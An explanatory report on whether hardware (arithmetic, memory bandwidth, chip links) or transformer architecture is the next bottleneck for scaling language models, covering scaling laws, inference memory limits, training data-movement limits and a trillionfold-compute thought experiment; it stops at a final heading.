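# Is Hardware or Architecture the Next Bottleneck for Scaling Transformers?

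## What exactly is being asked?

A transformer is a type of neural network that processes text, and increasingly images and sound, as a sequence of small pieces. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it. Since about 2020, developers have improved these models largely by scaling them up, with larger networks, more text and more computing power. Each step costs more than the one before, so it matters what will limit the next one. The limit could be hardware, which includes the chips, their memory and the links between them, or architecture, which is the design of the network. The main other candidate is the data used to train the models.

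### What a transformer does with a chip

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares each token with the tokens before it and mixes in information from the relevant ones. A small network then transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Throughout this process, the model multiplies the lists by numbers called parameters, which training gradually adjusts so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

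All this takes arithmetic, enough memory to hold the parameters and intermediate results, and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its memory. A large model does not fit on one chip, so it also needs fast links between chips. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations a second and reads 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, according to *All About Rooflines*, part of Google DeepMind's online textbook How To Scale Your Model. A chip can usually calculate and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long the work takes. Memory also fills up quickly. In the textbook's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a 64-layer model that trains on 4 million tokens at once produces 84 terabytes of intermediate results, unless its developers discard some and recompute them later.

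The arithmetic is the easiest of these to estimate. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the rule that most people still use:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and a FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition. The six is the number of operations per parameter for each training token. Two come from the forward pass, in which each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The other four come from the backward pass, which does two calculations of the same size as the forward pass, one to find how each parameter should change and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. Running a finished model needs only the forward pass, or about 2N FLOPs per token.

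Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. In the FLOP calculation, N counts only these active parameters, although memory must still hold all of them. Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. One H100 at its full rated speed would take about 3,800 years. A hundred thousand H100s would take about two weeks at that speed, but real training runs are slower.

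The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other. This work hardly matters for short texts, but its share of the total grows with the length of the text. In a model that represents each token as a list of about 8,000 numbers, it equals all the other work at around 64,000 tokens.

### What a scaling law predicts

What does all that arithmetic buy? A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error, or loss, falls as its inputs grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this form:

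L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The term with N is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the term with D is the penalty for having a finite amount of training text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

Two of DeepMind's own models illustrate the formula. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla had 70 billion, but Chinchilla trained on far more text, so the two runs used about the same amount of arithmetic. The fitted constants, which *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) recovered at full precision, give the following predictions.

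| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |

Gopher's data penalty was four times its parameter penalty. Even with infinitely many parameters, its loss would have fallen only to about 1.914, barely better than Chinchilla's loss with a quarter as many parameters as Gopher.

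In this report, the bottleneck is the input whose increase would now help most for its cost. Cost matters because ten times the tokens and ten times the parameters add the same amount of arithmetic, but they may differ greatly in price once somebody has to find the text or buy the memory. The answer holds only for now, because relieving one shortage makes another the bottleneck.

The formula's constants are less trustworthy than its form. When *Chinchilla Scaling* refitted the formula to data from the same experiments, B came out at 2,085 instead of 411, with a standard error of nearly 1,300. Researchers still widely use the fitting method, which runs an optimiser from each point on a grid of initial guesses (4,500 in the original version) and keeps the best fit, as *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes. That paper studies the "Rashomon effect", in which quite different sets of constants fit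 the same data about equally well but can give different predictions at untested scales.

A more serious limit is that the formula predicts loss, not abilities. Chinchilla answered 67.5% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, which was over 7% better than Gopher. No one could have worked out that result from a predicted gap of 0.05 in loss, let alone whether either model could write a working program. The formula's constants also apply to only one kind of network and one body of text, so a new architecture would need a new fit.

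### Why both inputs may be needed

Parameters and data cannot fully replace each other, and the same may be true of hardware and architecture. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer a deliberately extreme example:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A now stands for the quality of the algorithms and T for the computation available for training. Because of the "min", improving the algorithms beyond what that computation can support adds nothing. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate this.

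| Starting point | Capability | Double A only | Double T only | Double both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 10, T = 10 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| A = 10, T = 40 | 400 | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |

When A and T are equal, doubling hardware doubles capability, while improving algorithms alone does nothing. Doubling both quadruples capability, so better algorithms do help when hardware also improves. When T is 40, doubling either one has the same effect, so which one to call the bottleneck depends only on price.

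Nobody has fitted this equation to real models, and it reduces every kind of algorithm to a single number. But it still shows that "hardware or architecture?" may be a false choice. How false depends on how much each input relies on the other, which has to be measured.

### Three questions about hardware

People who say that hardware is the bottleneck can mean quite different things.

They may mean that better chips would help. A chip can improve by doing more arithmetic, holding more data or moving data faster, and these do not always improve together. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* compares the H100 with its predecessor, the A100. The H100 does arithmetic faster, but the largest training run it can do efficiently is smaller, because its memory bandwidth and its links to other chips did not improve as much.

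They may mean that more chips of the same kind would help. That is partly a question of money, factories and electricity, and partly a technical one. Epoch AI estimates that in training runs above roughly 10²⁸ FLOPs, moving data around a cluster of such chips takes longer than the arithmetic, and a growing share of the hardware sits idle. At the time of the estimate, the largest runs were about a hundred times smaller, as is the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP example above.

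Or they may be assuming, without saying so, that today's architecture could make use of either, which isn't guaranteed. The LSTM, the leading design for language before the transformer, processes text one token at a time, so a chip that can do thousands of operations at once is idle much of the time. Keeping the chips busy also doesn't ensure a good result. Gopher's full-sized training run made use of its hardware, but much of the arithmetic went into parameters that were trained on too little text.

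One can consistently think that faster memory would help a great deal, that another million of today's chips would help less, and that some abilities will need a new architecture no matter which chips are used.

### What counts as architecture

"Architecture" also needs care, because people often use it for any improvement in method. Chinchilla beat Gopher by changing the balance between model size and training data, while keeping the transformer architecture. Selecting better training text doesn't change the architecture either. Nor does using a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, or reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. These all belong to algorithmic progress, which covers every change in method, including changes in architecture, that gives the same performance for less computation.

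Replacing the LSTM with the transformer was a change of architecture, and so is switching to mixture of experts. Smaller adjustments to a network's shape probably don't count. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

Experiments do not always keep these factors apart. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* separates better data from better models by moving from the recipe of GPT-2, a 2019 model, to that of the more recent OLMo-2. But its "model" changes include the optimiser and the starting values of the parameters as well as the network, so the size of their combined effect would not show how much the architecture contributed.

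### Why one number can mislead

Analysts often combine hardware and methods into a single measure called effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI from Epoch AI, uses this measure. If new methods halve the FLOPs needed for a given result, effective compute doubles on the same chips. In *GATE*, better software raises the value of every chip already in use, while better hardware helps only those who buy it.

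*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain to measure a single improvement. The method compares the scores of two models trained with the same amount of computation C, one with the improvement and one without. It then estimates C′, the computation the old method would have needed to match the better score. The gain is C′ divided by C, so if the old method would have needed five times the computation, the gain is 5.

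This is a useful common measure, but the size of the gain depends partly on the test. Davidson and colleagues put the gain from InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human examples and preferences, at more than 3,900 for following instructions, but they found no gain on many other language benchmarks.

The gain also changes with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the single number with a function f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) of training compute to match the old method at C. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^−a with the old method and as C^−b with the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives f(C) proportional to C^(1−a/b). If a and b are the same, the gain is constant. If the new method has the steeper curve, its advantage grows with the budget.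 This happened in the paper's comparison of transformers with LSTMs, where the gain rose from about 8 to 29 as the target became harder.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) faces the same problem in measuring capabilities. Its main analysis fits a straight line between a model's capability score and the logarithm of its training compute, and assumes that better algorithms raise the whole line. If better algorithms make the line steeper instead, the same discovery helps a developer more when they have a larger compute budget. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calls an advance compute-dependent if it helps little or even does harm at a baseline compute budget but helps with more compute. A small laboratory could test such an architecture, see no benefit and drop it.

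The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers with ever larger training budgets. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays constant at a factor of two. One also cannot simply multiply the gains from separate improvements. In the same team's experiments, a set of changes that should have given a 21.7-fold gain by multiplication gave a 7.9-fold gain when combined.

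A statement such as "algorithms improve threefold a year" means little without a task, a budget and a baseline. It also needs to specify whether it refers to training models or running them, since *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that three similar-looking estimates, with halving times of six to eight months, mix the costs of the two. When a gain appears only at large scale, it makes little sense to credit it to the architecture or the hardware alone.

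To make the question usable, we can change either hardware or architecture while holding the other fixed. Suppose developers kept the transformers, data and training methods of late 2026 but had far more arithmetic capacity, memory and bandwidth, perhaps ten times as much or, at the extreme, a trillion times. What could they build that they can't build now? And would a new architecture on their existing chips improve their models more for the same money?

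## Which part of the hardware limits a transformer?

A transformer's speed can be limited by how fast its chips do arithmetic or by how fast they receive data, whether from their own memory or from other chips. If the chips are already waiting for data, making their arithmetic ten times faster will not make the model ten times faster. The amount of data needed for each calculation depends on what the model is doing, so the same chip can be limited by arithmetic speed while the model reads a question and by memory bandwidth while it writes the answer.

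### Arithmetic intensity

The arithmetic intensity of a job is the number of operations it does for each byte it reads from memory. A chip's balance point is the number of operations it can do in a second divided by the number of bytes it can read in a second. For an H100 this is 989 trillion divided by 3.35 trillion, or about 295 operations per byte. Memory speed limits jobs that do fewer operations per byte than that, and arithmetic speed limits jobs that do more.

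In *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, Singh (2026) calculates the intensity of writing text for a single user. For each new token, the chip reads every parameter from memory and does two operations with each. A parameter takes up two bytes at the common 16-bit precision, so the intensity is one operation per byte, while an H100 could do 295 operations per byte.

Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, takes up 140 gigabytes at this precision. A server with eight H100s, at its rated speed, needs 5.2 milliseconds to read all the parameters and 0.018 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so faster arithmetic would not get the answer to the user any sooner.

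Companies therefore serve many users at once, in a batch. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for every user in the batch. With N parameters of two bytes each, b users, F operations per second and W bytes per second, one step takes roughly

time = max(2N × b / F, 2N / W)

The two terms are equal when b = F/W, which is again about 295. Below that number, extra users add almost no time, so serving one person takes nearly as long as serving 295. Storing the parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 doesn't change this number, because it halves the bytes to read and an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast.

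Mixtures of experts need much larger batches. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so an average expert receives only 1/32 of the batch. Giving each expert 295 tokens would require about 9,400 users at once. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) estimates that a similar model does only about 11 operations per byte with a batch of 64.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

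The model can process all the tokens in a user's prompt together because it has them from the start. Processing a 2,000-token prompt uses the parameters as a batch of 2,000 users would, with about 2,000 operations per byte. Arithmetic is therefore the limit for prompts longer than about 300 tokens. When generating the answer, however, the model cannot start on a token until it has chosen the previous one.

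An eight-chip server running Llama-3-70B takes about 35 milliseconds to read a 2,000-token prompt and more than 10 seconds to write 2,000 tokens for a single user, although both require about the same number of operations. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) notes that companies often run reading and writing on separate servers, and that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU (Google's AI chip) solely for running language models.

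Speculative decoding partly avoids the problem of generating one token at a time. A small predictor guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all together. If the guesses are good, each reading of the large model's parameters yields several tokens instead of one.

### How conversations fill the memory

Parameters are only part of what a chip has to read. For every token, attention computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and compares each new token with the keys of all the earlier ones. To avoid computing them again at every step, the server stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Its size in bytes is

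2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for keys and values, and a head is one of several comparisons that attention makes in parallel. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, so at 16-bit precision each token of a conversation takes up 327,680 bytes. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes of memory, with 500 left after loading the parameters. That is enough for the following numbers of conversations.

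| Length of conversation | KV cache for one conversation | Conversations that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 2.6 GB | 190 |
| 128,000 tokens | 42 GB | 11 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 328 GB | 1 |

None of these batches reaches 295. At 128,000 tokens, the server's memory is full at 11 users, and its chips then spend about 22 milliseconds reading memory for every 0.7 milliseconds of arithmetic. So a shortage of memory capacity worsens the shortage of bandwidth by keeping the batch small.

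A larger batch would not fully solve the problem either, because users share the parameters but each conversation has its own cache. In Llama-3-70B, eight query heads use each stored key and value, so attention does about 8 operations per byte of cache no matter how many users there are. The chips read more cache than parameters once the batch reaches 54 users with 8,000-token conversations, or four users with 128,000-token conversations.

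The size of the cache depends heavily on the architecture. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 70,000 bytes per token (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). But even a compressed cache grows with every token, and it shares memory with the experts. *FastAFD* (2026) describes a model on four chips, each of which holds a quarter of the experts and has little memory left for the cache. Spreading the experts over a rack of 72 chips means each chip stores fewer parameters, which allows larger batches.

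### The memory wall

Engineers worried about this imbalance long before language models, and in 1995 William Wulf and Sally McKee named it the "memory wall". In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that over 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of servers grew by a factor of 3.0 every two years, while memory bandwidth grew by 1.6 and the bandwidth of links between chips by 1.4.

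These differences compound. After 20 years, arithmetic is about 59,000 times faster, memory 110 times and links 29 times. To keep the newer chips busy, a program would have to do about 540 times as many operations for each byte from memory, and about 2,000 times as many for each byte from another chip.

The table compares the H100 of 2022 with Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, to show whether the trend has continued. Rubin's arithmetic speeds are Nvidia's figures for a 40,000-chip site divided by the number of chips. Its memory figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, and its link speed comes from Nvidia's description of the platform.

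| | H100 | Rubin | Growth | Four years of the older trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 0.99 quadrillion | 4 quadrillion | 4× | 9× |
| 8-bit operations per second | 2 quadrillion | 17.5 quadrillion | 9× | 9× |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 6.6× | 2.6× |
| Bandwidth of links within a server or rack | 0.9 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 4× | 2× |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 288 GB | 3.6× | – |

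Memory bandwidth grew much faster than the older trend would predict. At 16-bit precision, the balance point fell from about 295 operations per byte on the H100 to about 180 on Rubin. The gap between arithmetic and memory bandwidth widened only because Nvidia put most of the extra arithmetic into lower precisions. With 4-bit parameters, Rubin can do 50 quadrillion operations a second, or about 2,270 per byte. Since each byte then holds two parameters, the balance point is a batch of about 570 users, compared with 295 for the H100 at 16-bit precision. By this measure, the gap roughly doubled in four years, while the older trend would have increased it 3.5 times.

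The extra bandwidth comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, rose by about 35% between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary memory became cheaper over a similar period.

### How memory limits the size of a model

Memory also limits how large a model a company can serve at a reasonable speed. The numbers below are one analyst's 2026 estimates of this limit, and they depend on assumptions about how companies serve their models.

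The calculation starts with the time a chip needs to read all of its memory once. On a GB200, from the Blackwell generation before Rubin, this takes about 24 milliseconds, because each HBM stack holds 24 gigabytes and delivers about 1 terabyte a second.

The analyst then sets a target speed of 80 tokens a second for each user. If speculative decoding yields three tokens per pass, each pass through all the model's layers can take at most 3/80 of a second, or 37.5 milliseconds.

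If a model is too large for one rack, the company can put the first layers on one rack and the next layers on another, in a pipeline. The analyst assumes that parameters fill half of the memory and conversations the other half. A token has to pass through every rack in turn, and reading the parameters takes 12 milliseconds on each. Reading the caches adds 12 milliseconds in total, however many racks there are, because each rack reads only the caches of the users it is serving at that moment. With R racks and a full reading time of t, a pass therefore takes

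(R + 1) × t / 2

Two GB200 racks take 36 milliseconds, which is just within the target, and three take 48. Each rack has about 14 terabytes of memory, so two have about 28. Half of this is for parameters, and a 4-bit parameter takes up half a byte, so the largest model has about 28 trillion parameters. For H100s, which have fast links only within a server of eight, the same calculation gives two servers and about 1.3 trillion parameters.

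| System | Time to read all memory | Systems in the pipeline | Total memory | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server (8 chips) | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 TB | 1.3 trillion parameters |
| GB200 rack (72 chips) | 24 ms | 2 | 28 TB | 28 trillion |
| GB300 rack (72 chips) | 36 ms | 1 | 20 TB | 20 trillion |
| Rubin rack (72 chips) | 13 ms | 4 | 83 TB | 83 trillion |

The GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200 and the same bandwidth, but its limit is lower. Its chips take so long to read all that memory that a second rack would miss the target. Rubin's racks hold about as much memory as the GB300's but read it almost three times as fast, and the limit quadruples.

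These limits depend on the assumptions. If users accepted 40 tokens a second, a company could chain five GB200 racks and serve a model with about 70 trillion parameters. If the model needed 8-bit parameters, every limit in the table would halve.

The same analyst estimates that serving memory limited model size in 2024, when the largest training runs could have supported models with about 4.2 trillion parameters, more than three times what H100 servers could comfortably run. The training runs of 2026 support models with about 10 trillion parameters, which fit on a single GB200 rack. If these estimates are right, training compute now limits the size of the largest models more than serving memory does.

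Racks in a pipeline process each token in turn, so an extra rack adds memory without making a token any faster. A company can instead spread each layer's experts over many servers, which then all read their memory at the same time. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek already does this, generating answers with groups of 144 chips in 18 servers joined by an ordinary data-centre network. Each group has 11.5 terabytes of memory, nine times as much as two H100 servers.

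Spreading experts across many chips increases network traffic, since every token has to travel to its experts and back in each layer. For DeepSeek-V3, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the network alone takes at least 14.8 milliseconds per pass, which limits each user to 67 tokens a second without speculative decoding. With the faster links inside a GB200 rack, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200 tokens a second. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), which presents a rival design that needs only 32 chips, says that very large groups of chips suffer from congestion and unpredictable delays.

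Still, 14.8 milliseconds would fit within the analyst's 37.5 milliseconds, so the limit looks flexible. The analyst accepts that experts can be spread more widely but doubts that this would stay fast enough for models many times larger than DeepSeek-V3, because those models would probably have more layers and so need more exchanges per token.

### Why very large training runs become harder

In training, the whole text is available from the start and the model processes millions of tokens at once. This resembles reading a very long prompt, so arithmetic speed usually limits each chip. The difficulty is dividing the work among many chips.

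*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes the model of training behind Epoch AI's estimate that data movement becomes a serious problem above roughly 10²⁸ FLOPs. Developers can divide the batch, the layers, the experts or the individual matrices among chips, and large runs combine all four. But with a fixed batch and a fixed model, adding chips makes each chip's piece smaller, which lowers its arithmetic intensity, the amount of arithmetic done per byte moved. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes n³ multiplications but moves only about 3n² numbers, so halving n halves the arithmetic per byte. An H100 working at 8-bit precision needs matrices with about 900 rows to keep its arithmetic units in full use.

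The chips also have to exchange results. If each group of chips trains a copy of the model on its own part of the batch, the groups must combine their proposed changes to every parameter after each step. *Tale of Two Cs* (Pati, Aga and colleagues) points out that this exchange can run while the chips work on other layers. But if several chips divide a single matrix, the next layer cannot start until they have combined their results. The paper's projections from experiments on older hardware suggested that communication would take up to half of the time in future training runs, and up to three quarters if arithmetic kept improving faster than networks.

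A larger batch would give each chip more work. But beyond a critical batch size, more examples hardly improve the estimate of how the parameters should change, so the extra arithmetic is mostly wasted. The critical size grows as models improve, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume it grows only with the sixth root of training compute. Under this assumption, a run with a thousand times more compute could use a batch only about three times larger.

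Delays set a harder limit, because layers and training steps must run in sequence. Suppose a model has 100 blocks, each with two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two rounds of calculation in the backward pass, and each of these four stages takes at least 9 microseconds. One training step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, no matter how many chips are used. About 2.2 billion such steps fit into three months. At 4 million tokens per step, the model would train on 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, and with one parameter for every 20 tokens, it would have 430 trillion parameters. By the 6 × N × D rule, this run would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOPs, and adding chips could not fit a larger one into the same three months.

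Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated possible improvements. Their baseline is a three-month training run on H100s, with a model that uses all its parameters for every token.

| Change | Size at which efficiency starts to fall |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs |
| Delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Fast links between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Same H100s, but batches that can grow much faster with compute | 3 × 10³³ |

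The largest gain is in the last row, which involves no new hardware. The limit grows roughly with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so a wider network with fewer layers would also help, provided that it learned as well. The apparent shortage of network cables is therefore partly a matter of architecture. However, the assumption about batches in that row is optimistic, and the paper treats it that way.

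These limits are not an immediate obstacle. The analyst who estimated the memory limits estimates the largest training runs for 2026 models at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, about one-fifteenth of the baseline. Cost may also limit training before bandwidth does. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOPs would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

### What runs short in each kind of work

Arithmetic is still the main limit on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but the network limits it almost as much. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links to comply with export rules. Zhao and colleagues measured useful arithmetic at 39 to 44% of the chips' rated 16-bit speed, depending on how one counts attention. Chips spent about a tenth of each step waiting for others in the pipeline. DeepSeek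 had also adapted the model to the network by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

Other developers seem to face similar delays. *Searching for Plans You Can Actually Build* (2026) cites figures of 32 to 47% for the share of step time spent on communication between experts in commercial training. Faster arithmetic would shorten only the rest of the step, so developers of mixture-of-experts models need better links between chips as well as better chips.

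Reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating text, because the model first has to produce many attempts at each task, called rollouts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects measurements in which rollouts take about 70%, 85% and more than 90% of the time in each step when the model can't be updated until they finish. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that a single round of rollouts takes 15 to 20 minutes with a 32-billion-parameter model, and that memory bandwidth is the main limit.

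*CTRL* (2026) reports that on a server with H100s, the units that multiply matrices were active only 10% of the time during rollouts but 56% of the time during learning. The chips used only 26% of their memory bandwidth during learning.

Suppose rollouts take 70% of a step and depend only on bandwidth, while learning depends only on arithmetic speed. Doubling the bandwidth would then shorten the step by 35%, and doubling the arithmetic speed by 15%. In practice, some answers are much longer than others, so the batch shrinks as the short ones finish, and a few chips may work on the last long answers while the rest wait. Better scheduling can recover some of this time. *CTRL* runs rollouts and learning on the same chips at the same time, so that rollouts use the bandwidth while learning uses the arithmetic, but both then have to fit in memory at once.

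Early measurements of Rubin fit the idea that memory bandwidth limits how fast a model writes answers. Rubin has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of the GB300, and Tom's Hardware puts its 4-bit arithmetic at 3.5 times the GB200's speed for training and 5 times for inference. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compared the two generations on DeepSeek's R1 model. Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 at up to 100 tokens a second per user, where batches can be large, and about four times as many at around 200, where batches have to be small. Faster arithmetic should help most when batches are large, so it is unlikely to explain the bigger gain. Memory bandwidth alone cannot explain a fourfold gain either, but Rubin also has faster communication between chips. The Rubin results are provisional because they came from a cloud company's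 tests on a single pre-production rack.

Many users, however, now ask models to read far more than they write. Suppose a programmer gives Llama-3-70B 100,000 tokens of code and asks for a change that takes 500 tokens. On the eight-chip H100 server, reading the code takes about 3.4 seconds of arithmetic. Writing the change takes almost 12 seconds, but the server can write for 15 such users at once, so each user's share of the server's time is about 0.8 seconds. For this kind of work, faster memory would shorten the programmer's wait, but faster arithmetic would do more to reduce the cost of each request.

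## What could today's methods do with vastly more hardware?

Many people expect that if arithmetic, memory and bandwidth all grew together, so that none limited the others, today's architectures and training methods would produce models with new abilities. Their argument has four premises: performance rises predictably with computation, the gains include useful abilities as well as lower prediction error, present methods can use the extra computation, and nothing else, such as training text, runs out first.

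### How well the premises hold up

The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted supports the first premise. In their formula, training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text takes a hundred times the computation and roughly halves the error that training can remove. A trillionfold increase in computation is six such steps and would leave about 1/64 of that error. No one has tested the formula at anywhere near that scale, but Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of an influential AI forecast, concludes that scaling laws have mostly held so far.

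A lower prediction error does not by itself show that a model can do useful work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the testing organisation METR, measures ability by how long tasks take people. If a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person an hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour. The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The 80% horizon was about one-fifth as long.

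*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares these horizons with the computation used to train each model. Models trained with ten times the computation could handle tasks about five times as long, or 3.2 times as long in a fit to four GPT models. The two estimates are close enough to guess the effect of the next tenfold increase, but over twelve orders of magnitude their predictions differ by a factor of about 170. Both estimates also combine the effects of more hardware and better methods. Qwen2 72B, for instance, used about as much training computation as GPT-3.5 but could handle much longer tasks.

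*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the same link to forecast time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete. It assumes that time horizons and spending on computation for research and development both grow at constant rates, and finds that a slowdown in computation would most delay AI's ability to complete the longest tasks. But when both grow steadily, their trends alone can't show how much computation contributes to longer time horizons.

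Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested the third premise almost directly in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They asked how good a transformer could get with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of web text. The standard approach, repeating the text and enlarging the model, soon stopped working. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, probably because it overfitted, learning the quirks of its training text at the expense of predicting new text.

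The team then made weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, up to 30 times stronger than usual. With this change, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, towards an estimated floor of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of three separately trained 300-million-parameter models brought the loss below that floor. The standard approach would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match the result of letting both the number of models and their size grow without limit.

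So a transformer could use far more computation, but only if its training changed. Even then, unlimited computation helped only about as much as having five times more text. The experiments were tiny compared with commercial training runs, though the fitted curves suggest that the advantage would persist with more text.

This makes the fourth premise the most doubtful. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while pretraining compute quadruples. Under the Hoffmann formula, giving Chinchilla infinitely many parameters but no new text would remove only about 37% of its removable error. These arguments often assume, without saying so, that more hardware comes with more data.

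### A trillion times more computation

In 2021, an AI forecaster published a thought experiment about what people could have built by the end of 2020 if computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers would have had only the ideas they really had up to 2020. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the video game StarCraft, each took about 10²³ FLOPs to train. Their counterparts in this scenario would get 10³⁵ FLOPs, which is about what three trillion H100s running at full speed could do in a year.

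Forecasters more often start with a technology and ask how much computation it would need. That assumes the technology is a sensible use of so much computation, when the same amount might achieve more if used differently. Starting with a fixed amount of computation and asking what today's methods could do with it avoids this assumption. It also makes the dispute about "just adding compute" more precise. With unlimited computation, blind search would eventually find some intelligent program, so the disagreement must be about whether some large but limited amount is enough.

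The forecaster proposed five projects.

OmegaStar would be a version of AlphaStar ten million times larger, with roughly as many parameters as a human brain has synapses. It would train on all 30,000 games in an online store, with as much practice at each as AlphaStar had at StarCraft. It would also learn to predict text, images and video, and talk with billions of people. The hope is that it would learn general skills instead of a separate strategy for each game.

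Amp(GPT-7) starts by training a transformer with 10¹⁷ parameters on 10¹⁷ pieces of text, sound and video. By the 6 × N × D rule, this takes 6 × 10³⁴ FLOPs, over half the budget. People then write a library of small functions for the model, such as one that checks a factual claim, and combine them into large "bureaucracies" that divide a task into parts and put the answers together. An evolutionary search runs 50,000 bureaucracies for 100 million function calls each, copies and varies the best ones, and repeats this for 50,000 generations.

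The Crystal Nights project would simulate evolution in a detailed virtual world, where simple creatures with virtual genomes live, breed and compete until some become intelligent. By one estimate, repeating natural evolution would take 10⁴¹ FLOPs, so the project would have to be a million times more efficient than nature.

Skunkworks would apply the extra computation to engineering. Each simulation of a design, such as a rocket engine, would use a million times more computation than before, and a search would try 1,000 variations of the design in each of 1,000 generations. On a smaller scale, an evolutionary search has already designed antennas for a NASA spacecraft. A pair of them reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair of the contractor's conventional design.

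In Neuromorph, researchers scan a brain and build a simulation that resembles the scan, filling in unknown details with plausible guesses. A standard neuron model takes 1.2 million operations per second, so simulating a whole brain for a year takes about 10²⁵ FLOPs. The budget covers 100,000 generations of 100,000 such simulations, with researchers adjusting the design after each generation.

The forecaster estimated a 90% chance that at least one of these projects, or a similar one, would produce transformative AI, meaning AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

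### What would the computation buy?

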